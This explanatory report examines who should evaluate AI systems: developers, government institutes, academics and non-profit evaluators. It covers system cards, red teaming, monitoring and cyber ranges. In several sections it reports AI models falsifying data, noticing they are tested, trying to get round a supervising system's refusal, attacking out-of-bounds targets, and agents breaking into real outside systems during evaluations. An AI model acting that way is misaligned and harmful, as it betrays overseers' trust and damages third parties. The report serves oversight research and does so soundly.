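# Who Should Evaluate AI: The Roles of Academic, Corporate and Government Researchers

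## What is AI evaluation, and who does it?

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what AI systems can do, how they behave, and how they affect people. In the simplest case, researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Regulators use them too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, relies on benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risk. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) that people choosing a system commonly rely on the developer's own documents instead of running tests themselves. The main document is the system card, in which the developer describes a model's tests and their results.

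A good evaluation result does not certify that a system is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that results provide much information beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model.

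Because AI evaluation depends so much on judgement, it matters who does it. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". University researchers could fill that role, as could government institutes and a young field of non-profit and commercial evaluators. Evaluation involves several quite different kinds of work, and a group suited to one may be very bad at another.

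### The stages of an evaluation

Any evaluation has five stages: choosing the question, designing the test, running it, interpreting the result and publishing it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, divides automated benchmark evaluations into three: defining the objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The five-stage division is more useful for asking who controls what, because different organisations can control different stages.

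In July 2025, for example, an international network of government institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each member, including Kenya's AI Safety Institute, contributed.

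Kenya's researchers only partly chose the question. They brought in risks from their own setting (fraud, phishing and impersonation), but other institutes had set the categories of harm. The Kenyan team then designed the new tasks, built tools for them, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. At the third stage, according to the published reports, the exercise's lead ran Kenya's tasks, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. Interpretation followed the lead institutes' scoring tools and framework, although Kenyan researchers contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Kenyan staff are among the co-authors of the final publication.

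Kenya took part in four of the five stages, but it is not clear that it could have repeated the test alone. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, yet the people best able to spot a wrong score in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring tool. Adan and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because Canada, a rich country, also has no documented record of running models in any of the network's three published exercises, and the documents do not show whether either country chose its role or had to accept it.

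An outside evaluator can also reach its own conclusions while the company keeps some control over what is published. In autumn 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studied how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic supplied internal data over about eleven weeks and let METR interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then made redactions that, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced.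 He wrote that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, but that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### The kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A second language model often does the grading. The network behind the joint tests, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends automated grading for its scale and consistency (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST says automated benchmarks suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that these benchmarks cannot meet every aim.

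Running an evaluation still takes skill. The network's guidance covers writing and debugging evaluation code, as well as elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A low score may reflect a weak model or weak elicitation. Another concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. NIST gives the example of a benchmark that records correct answers to maths problems while its users talk about mathematical reasoning.

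In red teaming, researchers try to get around a model's safeguards by any method that works, including misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, rather than following a fixed list. This approach is well suited to finding failures that emerge slowly. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the typical case, in which a model refuses a harmful request at first but complies after the user reframes it several times. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests built on single prompts and refusal rates can miss such behaviour.

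In an agentic evaluation, the model uses tools over many steps instead of giving one answer. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why this is difficult to evaluate, using the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct. An agent can make the correct booking and still make a huge mistake along the way, so the evaluator has to read the whole sequence of steps.

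An uplift study moves the measurement from the model to the person. Researchers compare how well people do a task with AI help and without it, usually by assigning them at random to one condition or the other. Biosecurity is one field of use, since a model that can answer biology questions may or may not help a novice in a laboratory. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, based on interviews with 16 practitioners, reports a recurring tension: standard methods of causal inference rest on assumptions that fast-changing AI systems strain. Official guidance is only now arriving. On 24 November 2026 the US government asked for public comment on a first draft, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

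Studies of effects in use examine what happens when people use a system under ordinary conditions. NIST has a programme of this kind, ARIA, whose staff combine expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Reuel and colleagues note that a researcher can measure bias in a model's outputs without knowing who will use it, but has to study the system where people rely on it to show that the bias feeds discrimination in, for example, hiring or lending.

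Access to the model partly determines what an evaluator can do with any of these methods. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and its internal workings. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model because the developer has published the weights. For other models, the developer decides how much access outsiders get and whether they get it before public release, when pre-deployment testing takes place.

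### Who does the testing

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have in-house programmes that evaluate models before and after release, and their staff can act on a weakness during training. The standing objection is that companies have an interest in their own models doing well. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

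Government institutes are the second group. Britain and the United States founded theirs in 2023, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that now have one. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that it had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

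Two of the better-known academic groups that evaluate AI, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, organised the 2024 workshop with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Humane Intelligence. Academics also work on the rules for testing. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers responded to NIST's draft benchmark guidelines with findings from their own work on the reliability of agents.

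The last group consists of independent evaluators, which are organisations outside both government and the developers. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are non-profits. Accenture, a consulting firm, is a commercial entrant. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with access like that of employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's subsequent agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted legislation on outside verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

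Researchers at non-profits differ from academics in who employs them, where their income comes from and how they deal with AI companies. The two groups are easily confused because many non-profit staff trained at universities and their papers look like academic papers. METR, for example, depends on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. A university group working through a public interface has less reason to be cordial, but it can examine much less. Classifying METR's work as academic would wrongly attribute to universities the access that METR negotiated for itself.

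The boundary is not always clear in individual papers. Reuel and colleagues include researchers at Stanford and many other universities, and staff of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They disclose that some co-authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the study.

### First, second and third party

A second set of terms describes the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Strictly speaking, first-party evaluation is done by the developer itself, second-party evaluation by outsiders under contract, and third-party evaluation by people independent of the developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call independent, third-party evaluation a cornerstone of AI accountability.

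Few people keep to the strict definitions. OpenAI applies "third-party" to all the outside testing it invites, including reviews of its methods and sessions in which subject experts probe a model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the term for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. Companies can also be third parties to one another. Reuel and colleagues examined 248 sources published after a model's release and classed 211 as wholly third-party and 17 as wholly first-party. The other 20 came from developers who had tested their own models alongside other companies', so they counted as both. OpenAI and Anthropic, though hardly disinterested, have also assessed each other's systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among recent positive developments.

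Much celebrated "third-party" testing is hard to classify under those definitions. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when the company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them. An unpaid non-profit that tests an unreleased model by invitation is not an ordinary contractor, but the developer can withdraw the terms it works under. Government institutes with voluntary agreements are in a similar position. The clearest third party is someone, often an academic, who pays for ordinary public access without asking anyone's permission.

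It is less clear whether such a person is independent in any useful sense. Adan and colleagues require that evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and model access. They also require the practical ability to run and repeat the tests, and institutions that last long enough to keep doing so. A university group may have no obligations to the developer and still fail the last two requirements because it lacks computing power, engineers or a grant that outlasts the project. Working more closely with a company can supply some of these resources, but it brings conditions on what the group may examine and publish. Evaluators therefore face a trade-off between openness and independence and access, money and specialised staff, and its terms differ from one kind of test to the next.

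## What can companies test that outsiders cannot?

A developer can run nearly any test that an outsider can, as well as tests that require resources outsiders can use only if the company gives them access. The important resources for evaluation are copies of the model saved during training, the training data, versions of the model without safeguards, records of how people use it, and the engineers who built it.

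### What the developer holds

Developers can use the copies of a model saved during training, called checkpoints, to see when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released on 3 September, reports how often Astra's written reasoning dealt with its own grading or monitoring at different points in training. The rate rose slightly as training went on, by amounts that varied with the dataset. An outsider who has only the finished model cannot track such changes. If that model never mentions its graders, the outsider cannot tell whether it has stopped reasoning about them or has only stopped writing that reasoning down.

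A model trained on a test's answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Usually only the developer knows what the training data included, and even the developer can get it wrong. Anthropic first stated that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. It then corrected this in its *System Card* (2025), which says the training had also included the public test set. It also replaced the public test scores in its chart with scores from a semi-private set on which it had not trained the model. An outsider could hardly have caught the mistake about the training data by questioning the model.

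A model's safeguards can make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave Astra 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats, and the model scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Many of the misses were refusals, and the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The true figure is somewhere between the two. An outsider using the public model can count the refusals but cannot put the same questions to a version that answers them. OpenAI has such a version, which it calls "helpful-only", and ran it on its tests of more advanced biological design. It scored about the same as the ordinary model on those tests, so refusals probably did not lower the ordinary model's score much.

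Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two products, but they are a single model with different levels of safeguards, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Fable, the version for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a researcher who tests it is measuring the model and its safeguards together.

Companies can also study records of how people use their models. In 2025 Anthropic sorted conversations with Claude and found that Claude helped people with their work in 57% of the use and did the work for them in 43%. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) adds that 37% of queries came from computing and mathematical fields, possibly because programmers like Claude. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, from some 235,000 people. A university group can survey users or recruit volunteers,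 but it cannot draw a sample like that.

The engineers matter because they can set questions that nobody else could, and they know the right answers. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to find 41 real bugs in the company's own research experiments. The answer key exists only because OpenAI's experienced researchers had already fixed the bugs, each of which took them hours or days. Astra scored 78%.

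### The tests in one system card

The Astra card contains several dozen tests, and an outsider could repeat some of them without asking anyone.

| Test | What a repeat would need | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench and HealthBench Professional (health questions) | Public questions and scoring rules, ordinary access to Astra | Yes |
| PostTrainBench Lite (improving small open-weight models) | Tasks from a public suite, one high-end graphics processor, five hours per task | Largely |
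| ExploitGym and three other public hacking benchmarks | Public tasks, a secure environment, a version of Astra with its cyber safeguards relaxed | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Predictions from unpublished laboratory data | The data and the helpful-only version | Only with permission from OpenAI and the data's owners |
| Debugging OpenAI's experiments; writing code for its own hardware | OpenAI's internal code and machines | No |
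| Replaying 54,218 coding tasks set by OpenAI staff | The staff's conversations and files | No |

When outsiders can repeat a company's test, they can catch its mistakes. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original run. Anyone with access to the model could have run HealthBench and noticed that the scores looked wrong. If OpenAI had made a similar mistake when replaying its staff's coding tasks, only OpenAI could have found it.

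Models can learn the answers to public tests during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known software flaws, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a private version containing only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The private result is more informative, but readers cannot check it themselves.

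The replay of staff tasks is probably the card's best example of evidence that only a company could produce. OpenAI took past coding sessions, kept each conversation unchanged up to its last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. A language model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then graded each ending for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73.

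This test is more realistic than most benchmarks because the tasks came from people doing their jobs, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol itself to judge how realistic the simulations were. Shown a real session beside Astra's simulated one, Sol mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). Astra also showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison without those sessions, and the gap remained. Outside researchers would want to try other monitors and judges, but they don't have the sessions to do so.

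Outsiders could often run "company-only" tests if the company lent them the material. SecureBio received helpful-only checkpoints of Astra. Apollo Research had access to a nearly final version for three days and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often remarked that it was in a test.

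Academic researchers also supply data for companies' tests. For one of its new biology tests, OpenAI relied on unpublished laboratory measurements from an academic collaborator. A test of prediction requires results that no model has had access to, and university laboratories regularly produce them.

### How much of its own research does Claude lead?

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that this evidence has to come from inside the companies. That seems right. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published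 research, AI systems went from about 20% to near-perfect scores in fifteen months, but those scores could not show whether Anthropic's own projects were going faster.

The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

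To place its work on the scale, Anthropic went through internal records, including staff Slack messages. The company acknowledges in its post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was used to measure itself.

That leaves outsiders with nothing to check, though the figure may be right. The percentage depends on how work is counted. If each task counts once, a hundred small code fixes outweigh one decision about what to train next. If hours of human labour count instead, the result could be very different. Separating AL3 from AL4 also takes judgement, because the boundary between "close direction" and "supervision" is unclear. The usual remedy is to give a sample of the records to human raters who have not seen the model's ratings and measure how often they agree. Outsiders cannot do this because the records are full of commercial secrets. They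 also cannot rule out that staff simply wrote more about Claude's part in their work in August than in February.

Press coverage adds no confirmation, because every outlet relayed the same company post. The reports also disagree on a second headline figure. Mint says AI either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, whereas The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes the 90% as collaboration alone.

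Other evidence supports the direction of change but does not test the figure itself. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, since the other three-quarters could limit the overall speed. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace refers instead to how fast the models themselves improved.

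It is unclear whether Anthropic's interests would push the figure up or down. A high number advertises Claude and supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development, while a low number would reassure people who worry about loss of control. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* notes that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measures. However, the results will not be comparable if every company uses its own model to rate its own records. Embedded evaluators may be the first people able to check the number, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic again said it would admit them.

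Other figures in the same post have the same problem. Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. The rate could be that low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor was lenient, and only someone who can read the unblocked transcripts can tell which. Anthropic also estimated that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. The Business Times reports that Anthropic called this figure conservative because it had classed work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. An outsider might classify the work differently, but would need access to it to do so.

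### The conflict of interest

A developer has a stake in every result it reports. It wants high scores on tests of usefulness and usually wants low scores on tests of danger, because a high danger score brings expensive safeguards or a delay. But a high score for hacking also shows customers how capable the model is. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating, was costly but also good publicity.

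A conflict of interest arises when a company chooses what to test, because it also decides which results count as alarming. OpenAI set the thresholds for concern on three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult. Astra scored well below all three thresholds, so changing them slightly would not have altered the conclusion, but it might for a stronger model.

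When a company designs a test, its training may end up aimed at that test. To avoid this, OpenAI wrote some tests after Astra's training had finished. In one of them, a supervising system refuses a request and OpenAI watches what the model does next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest effort, and Astra never did. A company running a test may also not try hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, and readers rarely see how hard it tried. When testing for these abilities, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which works against its own interest by making its models look more dangerous.

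An outside view made the most visible difference in interpreting results. OpenAI planted forbidden targets beside very hard hacking problems to see whether a model that got stuck would attack them. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort, and Astra in none. UK AISI ran a different simulation for the same card, in which Astra went after out-of-bounds targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's test alone would have shown no violations by Astra. To its credit, OpenAI published AISI's result and cautioned that its own result did not prove the model would respect every boundary. However, it did not expand its account of the limitations until 9 September, six days after the release.

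At the last stage, the company decides what the public sees. The card's account of Astra's safeguards, for instance, summarizes a longer internal report that OpenAI keeps private, partly because attackers could use it.

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. No regulator had ordered this, and no outsider could have run those tests on an unreleased model. The decision is the strongest evidence that company testing can override commercial interest.

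How far this generalises is less clear. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after finding over the summer that its agents had broken into outside systems. AISI had found the same weakness, a failure to stay within scope, in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with extra monitoring. The later model may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter, and only OpenAI has the results that would show which.

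### Rivals as checkers

One possible remedy is for competitors to test each other, since they have the skill and equipment that universities lack. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in early summer 2025 and published their findings in parallel that August. Each ran its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both relaxed some of the external safeguards on their models so the tests could run.

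Anthropic used simulated situations to test whether the models would flatter users, help with misuse, protect themselves from shutdown or undermine oversight. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. The Claude models also refused to answer factual questions up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more errors.

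Neither company used the exercise simply to criticize the other, and Anthropic's praise for o3 is hard to attribute to bias. Still, both had a reason to be tactful, since each knew the other was writing about it. Each company had developed its tests around its own models, so the tests may have suited the other's models less well. The models were also already on sale, so no release depended on the results. Rivals can bring expertise to testing a released model, but the larger limit is that a company would be less willing to share evidence only it holds, such as training data, checkpoints and staff records, with a competitor than with almost anyone else.

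### Keeping a test contained

A company can have the best material for testing and still test unsafely. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. These tests should have stayed in closed environments, but they reached real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

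OpenAI has since tightened its controls. It now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors all of the model's tool use, with alerts sent to staff who can stop a run. It paused work that did not meet the new standard until the work complied.

Universities also have to contain the models they test. ExploitGym, whose hardest tasks were at the centre of the Hugging Face incident, is an academic benchmark, and its updated version keeps the test environment offline throughout. Two of the best-funded companies in the field failed at containment, so a department with a capable graduate student and a rented server should not assume that it will succeed. A university group that runs such tests on a strong model needs isolation that holds even if the model ignores its instructions, and someone who watches the run and has the authority to stop it. Few research grants pay for these safeguards.

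A group without those skills can simulate the whole environment, as UK AISI did with Astra, so that the model has no real system to reach. This gives weaker evidence, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior. A model's belief that a target is fake does not offer protection either. AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

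## What can governments test that others cannot?

Governments have had containment failures too. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that their task did not call for. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and rethought how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work. It had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which a university department would be unlikely to get if its own test went wrong.

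### What the state brings

Some tests depend on unpublished information that governments hold about weapons and attackers. To find out whether a model could help someone cause a disaster, evaluators first work out the path from the model's help to the harm, which they call a risk model. They then write tasks for the steps where help would matter and try to decide in advance what score would be alarming. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about the routes to harm and the people who might take them. A university chemist can write hard questions about toxic substances but may not know which step has defeated past attackers, and a low score on a test of the wrong step is falsely reassuring.

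Evaluators cannot safely test the most dangerous abilities directly, so they use harmless tasks that resemble the real ones. Someone has to confirm that the tasks are similar enough, and for some weapons the people who can do this mostly work for governments. Working with secret information also requires secure computers and buildings, and staff with security clearances. Few university departments have these, and barring some of their own students from a laboratory is hard to reconcile with academic life.

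A permanent institute can also track AI abilities over several years. AISI has measured models' hacking ability since 2023, and gives each model the same limited budget on its short cyber tasks so that results stay comparable. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that two later models exceeded that trend. The estimate is uncertain for the newest models, because only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more and the models solve nearly all of them.

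The same record let AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. An academic who works only with open-weight models is therefore studying hacking ability some months behind that of the best closed models.

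Finally, public officials have to answer for what they do. AISI is part of Britain's science department, so ministers answer for it in Parliament and its director writes to parliamentary committees. This gives outsiders a way to ask about its tests, though it does not make the tests better.

### Three government evaluators

The British, American and European bodies differ most in what they can do when a developer says no.

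| | UK AISI | US CAISI (now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research on advanced AI's abilities, risks and safeguards | Testing for national security risks; work on standards | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Access | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Can demand access for an evaluation |
| Power to compel | None | None under the agreements | Yes, with fines |
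| Publication | Frequent posts and technical reports; some results in developers' system cards | Selected assessments | Must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but notes that only new legislation could give it a right to that access.

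The American centre also works by agreement, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 concerned voluntary testing. But the US government can put pressure on American developers in other ways. That same month, it temporarily restricted exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A company may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test when the government can suddenly cut off its foreign customers.

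Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

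These powers let the Commission investigate, but they don't give it a standing right to see every new model before release. AISI may still see more frontier models by invitation than the AI Office does by law, and the Commission has had only a few months to learn how to use its powers. The most interesting provision for universities lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. An academic appointed this way would have the threat of a fine behind a request for access, which no university can arrange for itself.

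### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

For several years AISI tested hacking mainly with short puzzles in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests a skill in isolation. A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines, and an attacker who gets stuck on one step may never reach the next.

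AISI built The Last Ones to test the whole sequence. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with a foothold inside and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates.

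The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and has the hacking tools that come with the Kali Linux operating system. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. When the history of a run grows too long for the model to handle, the software condenses it.

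AISI published these results in 2026:

| Model | Attempts | Complete attacks | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 16 of 32 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 | 3 | 22 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 10 | 6 | No figure in AISI's text |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | About 22 steps |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 10 | None reported | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |

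GPT-5.5's average comes from The Decoder's description of an AISI chart. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the most recent frontier models.

Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts at one checkpoint and six of ten at the next, but with so few attempts, two equally able checkpoints would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before, so this is better evidence of improvement. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a person who tested only one would have missed the change.

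It's also hard to tell why a model fails. A model that stalls at step 11 may lack the skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The token limit also matters, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens.

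The Last Ones has no defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had got inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### The harder test that fell at once

AISI's answer was Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains deliberate flaws, Zero Energy has no planted route in. It has the protections of a careful company, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that guards individual machines and a separate workstation for administrators. The agent starts without a password and has to gain control of the research section's Windows systems.

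AISI published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's flagship, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be the fastest run. AISI had not previously seen models do original security research of this kind, in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

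AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. Those reasons are valid, but other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was monitoring the network, and one Windows protection was off because it worked badly on simulated machines. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep inaccessible at the start. The results are strong evidence that Astra can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that it could get into one from outside.

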